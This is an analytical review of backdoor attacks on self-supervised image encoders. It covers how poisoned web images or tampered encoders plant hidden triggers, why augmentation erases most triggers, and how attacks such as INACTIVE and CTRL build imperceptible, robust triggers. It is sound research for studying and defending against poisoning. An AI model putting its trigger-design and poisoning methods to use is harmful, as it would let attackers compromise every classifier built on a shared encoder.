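# Imperceptible, augmentation-robust backdoor triggers in self-supervised image pretraining

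## How a few unlabeled images can plant a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training. The model handles ordinary inputs normally but makes an error the attacker chose when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Most research on backdoors in image models has dealt with supervised learning, where a model learns from pictures that people have labeled. Self-supervised learning (SSL) instead trains a model on unlabeled data, using a task built from the data itself. For images, this produces an encoder, a network that turns a picture into a vector of numbers called its embedding. Developers who have never seen the pretraining pictures then build classifiers on top of the encoder, so a backdoor in the encoder can affect all of those classifiers.

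Pretraining images often come from the web, in collections that nobody checks in full. Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), who believed their *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* was the first study of the problem, gave the example of SEER, a model pretrained on a billion public Instagram images. They were sure that nobody had inspected those images for signs of an attack. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, raise the same concern about the web-scale datasets behind newer encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2. An attacker can get images into such a dataset by publishing them online and waiting for a scraper to collect them.

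### From a photograph to a classifier

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a training method that makes two altered copies of each photograph. For each copy, it crops a random rectangle, scales the crop back to full size, may mirror it, distorts the colors (sometimes to plain gray) and may blur the result. Each random alteration is called an augmentation, and each altered copy is called a view. If the photograph shows a Rottweiler, one view may show the dog's head and the other a bluish flank and some grass.

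The encoder $f$ turns each view $\tilde{x}$ into an embedding $h = f(\tilde{x})$. A small second network, the projection head $g$, maps the embedding to a shorter vector $z = g(h)$, and the loss compares these vectors. A batch of $N$ photographs yields $2N$ views. For two views $i$ and $j$ of the same photograph the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{2N} \mathbb{1}_{[k \neq i]} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

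where $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, the indicator $\mathbb{1}_{[k \neq i]}$ leaves out the comparison of a view with itself, and the temperature $\tau$ is a positive constant that sets how sharply the loss separates near vectors from less near ones. The numerator grows as the two views of the Rottweiler come together. The denominator also contains the $2(N-1)$ views of all the other photographs in the batch, the negatives, and the loss falls as these move away. With a batch of 8,192 photographs, each pair has 16,382 negatives. After pretraining the developer throws the projection head away and keeps the encoder.

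The formula doesn't refer to the object in the picture, so training can lower the loss using anything the two views share. Chen, Kornblith and their co-authors found that random crops of one photograph tend to have similar color histograms, which are enough to tell photographs apart. A network trained on crops alone may therefore match views by color and learn little else. They added color distortion to remove this shortcut. A backdoor trigger is also a shortcut, but one that an attacker adds deliberately.

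Three other methods recur in the literature on these attacks. BYOL (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020, *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*) uses no negatives. It trains one network to predict a second network's output for the other view, and the second network's weights are a slow-moving average of the first's. SimSiam (Chen and He, 2020, *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*) uses neither negatives nor an averaged copy. It runs both views through the same encoder and blocks the gradient on one side of the comparison. MoCo (*Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, 2019) keeps negatives but takes them from a queue of vectors that a slowly updated copy of the encoder computed for earlier batches.

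All four pull the two views of a picture together, and all need some means of stopping the encoder from giving every picture the same vector, which would satisfy the pull perfectly. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, gave the two tendencies their names and a measure each. With embeddings scaled to length one, so that they lie on a sphere, alignment is the closeness of views of one image, and uniformity is the even spread of different images over the sphere:

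$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{pos}}} \|f(x)-f(y)\|_2^{\alpha}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = \log \mathbb{E}_{x,y \sim p_{\text{data}}}\, e^{-t\|f(x)-f(y)\|_2^2}$$

Here $p_{\text{pos}}$ draws two views of the same image, $p_{\text{data}}$ draws images independently, $\alpha$ and $t$ are positive constants, and lower is better for both. Wang and Isola then proved that as the number $M$ of negatives grows without limit, a contrastive loss of SimCLR's kind, less $\log M$, approaches

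$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{pos}}}\big[f(x)^{\mathsf T} f(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-\sim p_{\text{data}}}\, e^{f(x^-)^{\mathsf T} f(x)/\tau}\Big].$$

The left term is smallest exactly when the encoder is perfectly aligned. Perfectly uniform encoders, if they exist, minimize the right term. No encoder can be both perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform on a finite set of augmented images, because perfect alignment maps all augmented versions of an image to a single point, and finitely many points cannot cover a sphere.

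The theorem concerns losses with negatives, so it does not strictly cover BYOL and SimSiam. Papers on backdoors apply its vocabulary to them anyway, with some justification. Chen and He found that SimSiam's outputs spread over the sphere as long as the gradient block is in place. When they removed it, the outputs collapsed to a constant, and accuracy on ImageNet's thousand classes fell from 67.7% to 0.1%, the rate expected from random guessing.

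Embeddings that are aligned and spread out make it easier to train a classifier. If the images of a class gather in one patch of the sphere, a flat boundary separates them from everything else, and a developer needs few labels to find it. Researchers usually test embeddings with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the embeddings of a frozen encoder. Saha and colleagues trained theirs on 1% or 10% of the labeled images. Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, used 50 labeled images per class and a small two-layer network instead of a linear classifier.

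### What the attacker does, and does not, control

The attacker picks a target class, such as Rottweiler, that a classifier should assign to any image with the trigger. The attacker then adds the trigger to some photographs of Rottweilers and posts these poisons on the web. Some of them end up in the data used to pretrain an encoder. A developer later trains a classifier on that encoder with a small set of clean, correctly labeled images. The classifier works well, but when the attacker adds the trigger to a picture of a tabby cat, it labels the picture "Rottweiler".

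In Saha and colleagues' threat model, the attacker does not control training and does not need to know the encoder's architecture, the optimizer or the settings. Later papers on data poisoning keep these limits and add that the attacker can collect a small number of target-class images to work from. The attacker also has no access to the labels, and the attack does not need them. The classifier learns from the developer's own labels which region of the sphere is "Rottweiler", and if pretraining has moved triggered images into that region, it labels them Rottweiler too. The attacker does have to guess which classes a future developer will care about.

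A supervised backdoor is more direct because the target label is part of the loss. In Li and colleagues' account, its objective has the form $L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda L_{\text{poison}}$. The first term is the classifier's average prediction loss on clean pictures, measured against their own labels. The second is its average loss on the poisons, measured against the target class, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the attack relative to ordinary accuracy. In the simplest attacks of this kind, the attacker adds the trigger to a picture of a cat and labels it "Rottweiler". Anyone who compares the picture with its label can see that they don't match, however faint the trigger is. Supervised attackers who want to avoid this use "label-consistent" poisons, adding the trigger only to pictures that really belong to the target class.

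With unlabeled data, the attacker doesn't have to keep images consistent with their labels. A picture of a Rottweiler with a trigger on it contradicts nothing, because nobody has said what the picture shows. So when a paper on SSL describes its poisons as clean-looking or stealthy, it can only mean that a person or program examining the pixels wouldn't notice the trigger. This claim is weaker than its supervised counterpart in one way, since the defender never had labels to check against the images. It is also unclear how much an invisible trigger is worth. Saha and colleagues point out that inspecting a pretraining set by hand costs about as much as annotating it, and avoiding annotation was the reason for using SSL. If no one looks, even a garish patch may go unnoticed. Invisibility does help against spot checks and automatic filters, and later, when the attacker has to show the triggered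 picture to a working system.

### Poisoning the data or tampering with the encoder

Everything so far is data poisoning: the attacker contributes pictures and has no hand in what follows. A stronger kind of attacker trains or retrains the encoder and passes it on. This is encoder tampering, and BadEncoder is the example most papers cite. Such an attacker can write the backdoor into the loss. In the simplified form that Chen, Gui and colleagues give, tampering minimizes

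$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pr}}}[\mathcal{L}_{\text{cl}}] + \mathbb{E}_{x_s,\,x_r}\big[1 - \cos\big(f(x_s \oplus p),\, f(x_r)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cl}}$ is the ordinary contrastive loss on the pretraining set $\mathcal{D}_{\text{pr}}$, $x_s$ is any picture at all, $\oplus\, p$ adds the trigger to it, and $x_r$ is a clean picture of the target class. The added term instructs the encoder directly to give a triggered cat the embedding of a Rottweiler. A data poisoner can only hope that the ordinary loss produces the same result as a side effect.

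Chen, Gui and their co-authors treat tampering, in which the attacker controls the training, as an upper bound on what poisoning could achieve, and report that earlier poisoning attacks are far less successful. Comparing the two is reasonable as long as the reader remembers this difference in control. A success rate near 100% in a tampering paper is very little evidence of what an attacker can do with a few pictures on the web.

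Other comparisons also need care. Li and colleagues include PoisonedEncoder among their baselines and measure it at 11.1% on ten classes, about the level of chance. But they tested whether a trigger works on any input, and PoisonedEncoder was built to redirect specific inputs. Attacks on encoders that learn from captioned images differ too, because the attacker can also alter the text. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* that attacks are generally harder without control of the text.

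### The visible patch

Saha and colleagues' attack is the baseline for nearly all later work. Their trigger is a small colored square, made by enlarging a random 4 × 4 grid of colors to 50 × 50 pixels with smoothing. They pasted it at random positions on half of the training images of one target class in ImageNet-100, a set of 100 classes drawn from ImageNet. This poisoned about 650 images, or 0.5% of the data. They pretrained encoders with MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF (a relative of BYOL that also pulls a picture toward its nearest neighbors), then trained a linear probe on 1% of the labels. To test the attack, they pasted the trigger on every validation image and counted how many images of other classes the probe assigned to the target class.

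Over ten pairs of target class and trigger, the counts averaged 461 for MoCo v2, 1,442 for BYOL and 830 for MSF, or roughly 9%, 29% and 17% of the 4,950 validation images from other classes. Encoders without the backdoor gave counts between 13 and 23 on the same patched images. The backdoor did not reduce accuracy on unpatched images. The counts varied widely between pairs. With BYOL, they ranged from 289 for the vacuum cleaner to 3,682 for the gas mask. Each target class had its own trigger, so the experiment does not show whether the class or the patch caused the difference.

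Two further tests link the effect to the matching of views. Jigsaw and RotNet, older SSL methods that solve puzzles about an image's layout or rotation and never compare two views, produced only about 60 false positives each, hardly more than without poisons. When the trigger appeared in only one of a poisoned image's two views, MoCo v2's false positives fell from 461 to 52. The researchers concluded that the encoder learns to detect the patch because it is a rigid, easily recognized feature common to both views, and that the encoder associates the patch with the target class because the patch appears only on images of that class.

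Later papers report percentages instead of counts. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the classifier assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy, abbreviated ACC or BA, is the classifier's accuracy on images without a trigger. The poisoning rate is the share of the pretraining set that is poisoned. An ASR has to be compared with chance. Li and colleagues compute it over the whole test set, including the target class, so a classifier unaffected by the trigger would still have an ASR of about 10% with ten equally large classes and about 1% with a hundred.

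They also re-measured the patch attack at a poisoning rate of 1%, as a baseline for their own attack, CTRL, which hides the trigger in an image's frequencies. Two years later, Sun and colleagues measured the patch attack again at the same rate. Their own attack tunes the trigger against a stand-in encoder.

| Dataset | Encoder and source | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | No backdoor, Li and colleagues | 9.9% | 12.2% | 11.8% |
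| | Patch, Li and colleagues | 33.2% | 46.2% | 53.1% |
| | Patch, Sun and colleagues | 20.8% | 17.0% | 12.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | No backdoor, Li and colleagues | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| | Patch, Li and colleagues | 4.2% | 6.3% | 4.9% |
| | Patch, Sun and colleagues | 33.6% | 41.6% | 10.2% |
| ImageNet-100 (100 classes) | No backdoor, Li and colleagues | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| | Patch, Li and colleagues | 10.2% | 7.6% | 5.5% |
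| | Patch, Sun and colleagues | 6.2% | 13.9% | 13.1% |

On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 images, Li and colleagues report that the patch attack works between a third and half of the time, with clean accuracy near 80%, while Sun and colleagues report a success rate barely above chance for SimSiam. On CIFAR-100, Sun and colleagues report the higher success rates, by a factor of eight for SimCLR. The two groups evidently trained their encoders differently, since Sun and colleagues' were about ten points more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, but neither group isolated the cause of the disagreement. On ImageNet-100, the attack's originators had more success than either group. At 1% poisoning, their MoCo v2 encoder gave 1,683 false positives, a rate of about 34%. Li and colleagues shrank the ImageNet-100 images to 64 × 64 pixels, which may partly explain the gap. Their introduction also gives the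 patch attack's success rate on ImageNet-100 as 2% or less, which neither their own table nor the original counts support. That figure would fit the original test on all thousand ImageNet classes, where the encoder assigned 1,013 of 50,000 validation images to the target class.

In that larger test, the target was Rottweiler, but the classes that gained the most images from the patch also included Doberman, Staffordshire bullterrier and schipperke. The trigger had moved images toward dogs in general, and only some of them were classified as Rottweilers. An ASR leaves out this broader effect because it counts the other images as failures.

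Poisoning 1% of a dataset can mean poisoning a large share of the target class. In CIFAR-10, 1% is 500 images, a tenth of the class. In CIFAR-100 it is also 500, as many as the class contains. On ImageNet-100, Saha and colleagues reached 1% by poisoning every image of the target class, and with MoCo v2 the effect had nearly vanished at 0.05%. They suggest, but did not test, that a few hundred poisoned images might be enough in a much larger dataset, because a tiny rate could still mean many examples of one class. If the rate is what matters, poisoning 1% of a billion scraped images would take ten million poisoned images.

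## Why random augmentation erases most triggers

The developer's training code crops each poisoned image, shifts its colors and sometimes turns it gray before it reaches the encoder. Supervised training also augments its images, but it benefits less from strong augmentation. When Chen, Kornblith and colleagues raised SimCLR's color distortion from an eighth of its standard strength to full strength, a linear probe's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 59.6% to 63.2%, and adding blur raised it to 64.5%. The same changes lowered a supervised network's accuracy from 77.0% to 75.4%. Developers who use SSL therefore have a reason to augment strongly even if they aren't concerned about attacks, and a trigger borrowed from the supervised literature faces stronger augmentation than its designers had to plan for.

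### Survival and distinctness

Li and colleagues call a trigger augmentation-resistant if it is likely to remain in an image after augmentation. To make this exact, let $\mathcal{T}$ be the distribution from which the developer draws augmentations, and let $x \oplus p$ be the picture $x$ with the trigger $p$ added. The trigger's survival rate is then

$$R = \Pr_{t_1, t_2 \sim \mathcal{T}}\big[\,p \text{ is recognizable in both } t_1(x \oplus p) \text{ and } t_2(x \oplus p)\,\big].$$

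The definition covers a pair of views because the loss compares pairs, and Saha and colleagues' patch attack almost stopped working when the trigger appeared in only one of the two. The meaning of "recognizable" depends on the trigger. A patch must lie entirely inside the crop, on a strict reading, and a tint must keep some color.

Besides surviving augmentation, the trigger must be distinct, meaning that no augmentation the developer might draw should turn the plain picture $x$ into something close to $x \oplus p$. Suppose the trigger is a slight warm tint. Color jitter, which randomly shifts brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, will give thousands of clean pictures a similar tint in one view but not the other. The loss falls when the encoder embeds those two views alike, so the encoder learns to ignore warm tints, including the attacker's.

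Robustness to augmentation can mean that a trigger survives augmentation or that it is distinct from the changes augmentation makes. These properties are easy to confuse, but a trigger can have one without the other. The warm tint survives every crop, but it is not distinct because standard augmentations can produce similar tints. A small square of odd colors in a corner is distinct because no standard augmentation adds one, but most crops remove it.

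### What cropping leaves of a patch

In Li and colleagues' version of the attack, the CIFAR-10 pictures are 32 × 32 pixels, the patch is 5 × 5, and the crops cover between 20% and 100% of the picture. A 23 × 23 crop covers about half the picture and can start at any of $32 - 23 + 1 = 10$ positions along each axis, so there are 100 possible crops. A patch in the lower-right corner stays whole in only 1 of them, the crop that starts at the last position on both axes. A patch in the center stays whole in all 100. A patch placed at random has 28 possible positions along each axis, and averaging over them gives the middle row below.

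| Position of the patch | Whole in one view | Whole in both views | ASR on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-right corner | 1% | 0.01% | 10.5% |
| Random | 46% | 31% | 33.2% |
| Center | 100% | 100% | none reported |

The last column comes from Li and colleagues, who moved the patch to a fixed corner to test their suspicion that augmentation was spoiling the attack. The ASR dropped to about chance, and the same happened with BYOL and SimSiam and on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100. The closeness of 31% and 33.2% is a coincidence, because an ASR is not a survival rate. On CIFAR-100, the images are the same size and crops affect the random patch in the same way, yet its ASR with SimCLR was 4.2%, so a trigger must survive augmentation to work but may still fail if it does.

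Real crops vary in size, so the difference between corner and center patches is less clear-cut. A 31 × 31 crop has only two starting positions along each axis, so it keeps the corner patch a quarter of the time. A 15 × 15 crop keeps even the centered patch whole in only 121 of 324 possible positions. Surviving patches also change size. When the training code scales a 23 × 23 crop back up to 32 × 32, a patch 5 pixels wide becomes about 7 pixels wide, and the encoder has to recognize it at both sizes.

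Instead of leaving survival to luck, Chen, Gui and colleagues maximize a probability of this kind. They make each poison by joining two photographs, a picture $x_r$ of the target class and an unrelated picture $x_s$ carrying the trigger, side by side or one above the other. They then choose the layout to make the following event as likely as possible for two random crops $\mathcal{V}_1$ and $\mathcal{V}_2$:

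$$\Pr\big[(p \subseteq \mathcal{V}_1 \subseteq x_s \oplus p)\ \wedge\ (\mathcal{V}_2 \subseteq x_r)\ \wedge\ (\mathcal{V}_1 \cap \mathcal{V}_2 = \emptyset)\big]$$

One crop should contain the trigger and stay inside the unrelated picture, and the other should stay inside the target-class picture. The two crops should not overlap. The best place for the trigger is the center of the unrelated picture, which agrees with the arithmetic above.

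This attack needs the trigger in only one view, which seems to contradict what Saha and colleagues found. The likely explanation is that in their test both views still showed the Rottweiler, so the encoder could match the dogs and ignore the patch. Chen, Gui and their co-authors prevent this by keeping the crops apart, so that one view shows a triggered panda, the other shows a Rottweiler, and the encoder has little else to match. The survival rate $R$ is therefore the right measure for attacks that add a trigger to an ordinary photograph, but composite poisons need a different one.

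### What grayscale leaves of a color

Cropping is less likely to remove a trigger that covers the whole picture, but such a trigger may still depend on color. Li and colleagues turned each view gray with probability 0.2, a common setting. If a trigger changes only color and leaves brightness alone, both views keep it with probability $0.8^2 = 0.64$. Both lose it 4% of the time. In the remaining 32% of pairs, only one view has the trigger. Such a pair wastes a poisoned image and also trains the encoder to treat the triggered view and the gray view alike.

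Li and colleagues' trigger, CTRL, is of this type because it alters only the two color channels. Their mathematical account of the attack assumes that the trigger's feature is exactly the same before and after augmentation, which cannot be true for a view with no color. The attack still reached an ASR of 85.3% on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, so the trigger did not have to survive every augmentation for the attack to work.

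Color jitter makes it even rarer for a trigger to survive unchanged. Li and colleagues applied it to each view with probability 0.8, so the chance that both views escape both jitter and grayscale is $(0.2 \times 0.8)^2$, or about 2.6%. Nearly every pair changes a color trigger somewhat, so the attacker needs one that stays recognizable after its hue and saturation shift. Blur, which their pipeline left out, damages finely detailed patterns more than tints. Sun and colleagues' attack applies simulated augmentations while it tunes the trigger, so they don't have to work through such cases by hand.

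### Invisible triggers from supervised learning

*Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the main study of distinctness, and it introduced an attack called INACTIVE. The attacker tampers with a clean, already trained encoder and knows the SSL method and the exact augmentations used to train it.

Before designing their own trigger, Zhang and colleagues tried several that work well against supervised classifiers. WaNet warps the image slightly, ISSBA uses a network to compute a faint pattern for each image, and Kelvin and Xpro2 are Instagram filters that recolor the image. They implanted each trigger with BadEncoder's procedure, in place of its usual patch. They pretrained encoders on CIFAR-10 or STL-10, another ten-class dataset, and tested them with classifiers for other datasets, including traffic signs (GTSRB) and house numbers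 (SVHN). The table gives averages over six pairs of datasets. PSNR measures, in decibels, how little a trigger changes the pixels, so a higher value means a fainter trigger.

| Trigger | Average ASR | Average PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 10.9% | 14.4 dB |
| Xpro2 filter | 21.5% | 17.8 dB |
| Kelvin filter | 25.9% | 16.2 dB |
| CTRL | 29.3% | 32.4 dB |
| Visible patch (DRUPE, another tampering attack) | 96.9% | 14.2 dB |
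| INACTIVE | 99.1% | 41.1 dB |

In a separate test on an encoder that Google had pretrained on ImageNet, ISSBA averaged 11.0% and INACTIVE 98.7%.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a trigger fails when the encoder cannot distinguish it from the alterations that pretraining taught it to ignore. As evidence, they trained a classifier to separate WaNet images from SimCLR's augmented images using a SimCLR encoder, and it performed poorly. The two groups also mix together in a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings. Faintness doesn't explain why the triggers failed. WaNet, as run here, was hardly invisible at 14 dB and changed the pixels about as much as the visible patch did, yet it still performed at chance on CIFAR-10 and STL-10.

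Resemblance between triggers and augmentations can't be the whole explanation. On traffic signs, the Kelvin filter succeeded 73% of the time with the encoder pretrained on STL-10 and 2.5% of the time with the one pretrained on CIFAR-10. CTRL showed the opposite pattern, with 8% success on the STL-10 encoder and 98% on the CIFAR-10 one. Each comparison used the same trigger and SSL method, so something about the pretraining data must also matter. Resemblance also doesn't explain why WaNet, which warps the image, was the least successful trigger, since none of the standard augmentations does that. Zhang and colleagues argue that a trained encoder ignores a wider range of changes than it saw in training, a "learned augmentation space" that covers most small invisible transformations. That may be true, but nobody has mapped this space without relying on whether attacks work, so the explanation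 is hard to refute.

The comparison with supervised learning also changes both the type of learning and the attack method, since the supervised tests used ordinary poisoning with labels and the SSL tests used BadEncoder. With ISSBA, retraining cut average clean accuracy from 83.6% to 75.5%, so the retraining itself may have gone badly.

### A theorem about perfect encoders

Zhang and colleagues also give a formal argument. Let $\mathcal{S}_{\mathcal{A}}$ be the set of augmentations that the developer uses. An encoder $\mathcal{F}$ is perfectly trained, in their sense, if

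$$s\big(\mathcal{F}(\mathcal{A}_1(x)),\, \mathcal{F}(\mathcal{A}_2(x))\big) = 1 \quad \text{for all } x \in \mathcal{X} \text{ and all } \mathcal{A}_1, \mathcal{A}_2 \in \mathcal{S}_{\mathcal{A}},$$

where $s$ is a similarity that reaches its maximum of 1 only when two embeddings are identical, and $\mathcal{X}$ is the space of all inputs. Write $\mathcal{I}$ for the operation that adds the trigger. Their Theorem 3.1 states that nobody can inject a backdoor into a perfectly trained encoder if $\mathcal{I}$ belongs to $\mathcal{S}_{\mathcal{A}}$.

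The proof takes a few lines. Because the encoder is perfectly trained, $\mathcal{F}(\mathcal{A}_1(x)) = \mathcal{F}(\mathcal{A}_2(x))$ for any two augmentations. The trigger operation is itself one of the augmentations, so it can take the place of either:

$$\mathcal{F}(\mathcal{I}(x)) = \mathcal{F}(\mathcal{A}(x)) \quad \text{for all } \mathcal{A} \in \mathcal{S}_{\mathcal{A}}.$$

A triggered picture of a cat therefore has the same embedding as every ordinary view of that cat. This contradicts the goal of a backdoor, which is to give the triggered picture a different embedding so that a classifier can label it differently. If the augmentations include leaving the picture unaltered, which is reasonable when each step may do nothing, then $\mathcal{F}(\mathcal{I}(x)) = \mathcal{F}(x)$, and any classifier built on the encoder must give the triggered cat the same label as the clean cat.

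No real encoder satisfies the theorem's premise, which requires perfect agreement on every possible input, including images unlike any in the training set. Even a SimCLR encoder that matched views perfectly under its training loss might not satisfy it, because the loss compares projections, and different embeddings can have the same projection. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary of what a trained encoder ignores is imprecise, and they informally extend the theorem to triggers that only approximate an augmentation.

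"Impossible to inject" is also a stronger claim than the proof supports. The proof shows that an encoder can't be perfectly invariant to every augmentation and also react to one of them. But an attacker who tampers with an encoder changes its weights, and the changed encoder need not remain perfectly trained. The attacker could sacrifice some invariance to get a backdoor. The poor results for the Kelvin filter are therefore an experimental finding that the theorem makes plausible but doesn't entail.

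### How INACTIVE finds its trigger

INACTIVE trains a small image-to-image network, the injector, to add a trigger that no augmentation would produce. The injector's changes depend on the picture, so there is no single fixed pattern. Grayscale and color jitter act on color, so Zhang and colleagues measure the distance from augmented pictures in color terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{disentangle}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_s|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}_s} \Big( \|H(x') - H(\tilde{x})\|_2 + \|S(x') - S(\tilde{x})\|_2 + \|V(x') - V(\tilde{x})\|_2 + \|L(x') - L(\tilde{x})\|_2 \Big)$$

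Here $\mathcal{D}_s$ is the attacker's own collection of unlabeled pictures (50,000 in the main tests), $x'$ is the triggered version of $x$, and $\tilde{x}$ is an augmented version. The HSV and HSL color spaces describe a color by its hue ($H$), its saturation or vividness ($S$), and its brightness. HSV measures brightness as value ($V$), the largest of the color's red, green and blue amounts, while HSL uses lightness ($L$), which is halfway between the largest and the smallest. Because of the minus sign, the loss falls as the triggered picture moves away from the augmented one. This distance is only a proxy for distinctness, because a triggered picture can be far from one random view and close to another that the developer could just as easily have drawn.

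A second loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{alignment}}$, is the usual tampering term, which pulls the embeddings of triggered images toward those of reference images from the target class. Despite its name, it is unrelated to Wang and Isola's alignment between views of one image.

Pushing the colors away from those of augmented pictures could make the trigger obvious, so a stealth loss keeps $x'$ close to the original:

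$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stealthy}} = \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}_s} \lambda_1 \mathrm{LPIPS}(x', x) + \mathrm{WD}(x', x) - \lambda_2 \mathrm{PSNR}(x', x) - \mathrm{SSIM}(x', x)$$

LPIPS uses a neural network's features to estimate how different two images look. WD, the Wasserstein distance, compares the distributions of triggered and clean images after a feature map that the formula omits. SSIM measures structural similarity and equals 1 for identical images. The injector minimizes $\mathcal{L}_{\text{stealthy}} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{disentangle}} + \beta \mathcal{L}_{\text{alignment}}$, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 5$ in the main tests. Training alternates between updating the injector and updating the encoder. The encoder minimizes the alignment loss plus two terms that keep its embeddings of clean and reference images near their original values.

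The average ASR over the six dataset pairs was 99.09%, and no pair fell below 97.9%. Clean accuracy averaged 73.10%, against 72.96% for the untouched encoders. SSIM averaged 0.9763 and PSNR 41.07 dB, but the trigger was much more visible for the encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 and tested on STL-10, where PSNR was 24.1 dB. For the encoder pretrained on STL-10 and attacked through SVHN, one of the paper's tables lists 45.7 dB and another lists 25.7 dB, without explanation. On encoders trained with MoCo, BYOL, SimSiam and SwAV (which learns by clustering), ASR averaged 99.62%, but PSNR was lower, averaging 28.4 dB.

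Zhang and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by removing parts and measuring the ASR again after pretraining on STL-10. In the full method, the injector trains on the stealth and disentangling losses before the attack itself begins.

| Version of the attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 99.6% | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| No advance training of the injector | 75.3% | 73.3% | 13.9% |
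| No advance training and no disentangling loss | 67.8% | 52.3% | 62.6% |
| No alignment loss for the injector | 10.2% | 7.5% | 23.4% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the third row as the effect of removing the disentangling loss, but their table marks the advance training as missing too, so it is fairer to compare the second and third rows. In that comparison, the disentangling loss adds about 7 points on CIFAR-10 and 21 on GTSRB, but on SVHN the attack does far better without it. In the last row, an injector that kept the disentangling loss but got no signal from the encoder did about as badly as the borrowed triggers. Moving the trigger away from the augmentations was therefore not enough, and much of INACTIVE's success probably comes from training the trigger and the encoder together. The disentangling loss helped more clearly in a noise test. Under Poisson noise, which imitates the grain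 of a camera sensor, the ASR stayed near 100% with the loss and ranged from 12% to 61% without it.

In the published losses, the encoder receives the whole triggered picture $x'$ without augmentation, so the trigger never has to survive a random crop or a conversion to gray during the attack. A data poisoner therefore can't infer from a 99% attack success rate in these conditions whether the same trigger would work in somebody else's pretraining set.

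### Whether the theorem binds a data poisoner

A poisoner's trigger is in the data from the start of training, when the encoder is far from perfect, but this timing alone doesn't exempt it from the theorem. The proof concerns only the finished encoder. If pretraining ended with a perfectly trained encoder, a trigger inside $\mathcal{S}_{\mathcal{A}}$ would do nothing, no matter when it had entered the data. Like tamperers, poisoners escape the theorem because real encoders are imperfect and because an attacker can choose a trigger that isn't an augmentation.

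A trigger's resemblance to an augmentation should hurt a poisoner more than a tamperer. A tamperer can add a term to the loss that counteracts what the encoder has learned to ignore, but a poisoner has only the ordinary loss. If the trigger is a tint and 1% of the pictures are poisoned, color jitter on the other 99% trains the encoder to ignore it. The clean pictures provide no such training against a pattern that no augmentation produces. This argument is based on how the loss works, and the experiments so far don't test it directly.

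CTRL is the only low-visibility trigger here with results from both kinds of attack, and it worked better for the weaker attacker. Li and colleagues used it to poison CIFAR-10 and measured an ASR of 85.3% with SimCLR. Zhang and colleagues implanted it through BadEncoder and measured an average ASR of 29.3%. The comparison is rough because Li and colleagues pretrained and tested on the same dataset, while Zhang and colleagues averaged over transfers between different datasets. The theorem explains neither number, since no standard augmentation adds CTRL's regular pattern to the color channels.

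Zhang and colleagues tested WaNet and the Instagram filters only through BadEncoder, where they failed, so the results don't show how such triggers would perform when used to poison pretraining data. A direct test would poison a pretraining set with a trigger that is itself an augmentation, such as a fixed hue shift within color jitter's range, and then train an encoder on it from scratch.

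## Triggers written into image frequencies

A trigger that covers the whole picture appears in every crop. It can also be faint, because a change of a few levels per pixel adds up to a strong signal when it follows a regular pattern across a thousand pixels. CTRL, an attack by Li and colleagues, relies on both facts. Its trigger is a pair of fine waves in the picture's colors. The attacker creates them by changing a few numbers in the picture's discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses.

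### The discrete cosine transform

The DCT rewrites the brightness values in a row of $N$ pixels as a sum of $N$ cosine waves, numbered from 0 to $N-1$. Wave 0 is flat, and wave $u$ completes $u/2$ cycles across the row, so higher-numbered waves have finer ripples. The transform computes one coefficient for each wave, which gives the amount of that wave in the row.

A row of four pixels with values 10, 20, 20 and 10 has the coefficients 30, 0, −10 and 0. The flat wave has the value ½ at every pixel, so it contributes 15 to each. Wave 2 has the values ½, −½, −½ and ½, so its coefficient of −10 lowers the outer pixels by 5 and raises the inner ones by 5, which restores the original row. Raising only the third coefficient by 4, from −10 to −6, changes every pixel by 2, and the row becomes 12, 18, 18 and 12.

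A picture needs waves in two directions. For a 32 × 32 picture with the value $f(i,j)$ in row $i$ and column $j$, the coefficient at frequency $(u,v)$ is

$$F(u,v) = c(u)\,c(v) \sum_{i=0}^{31}\sum_{j=0}^{31} f(i,j)\,\cos\!\Big[\frac{(i+\tfrac12)\pi u}{32}\Big]\cos\!\Big[\frac{(j+\tfrac12)\pi v}{32}\Big]$$

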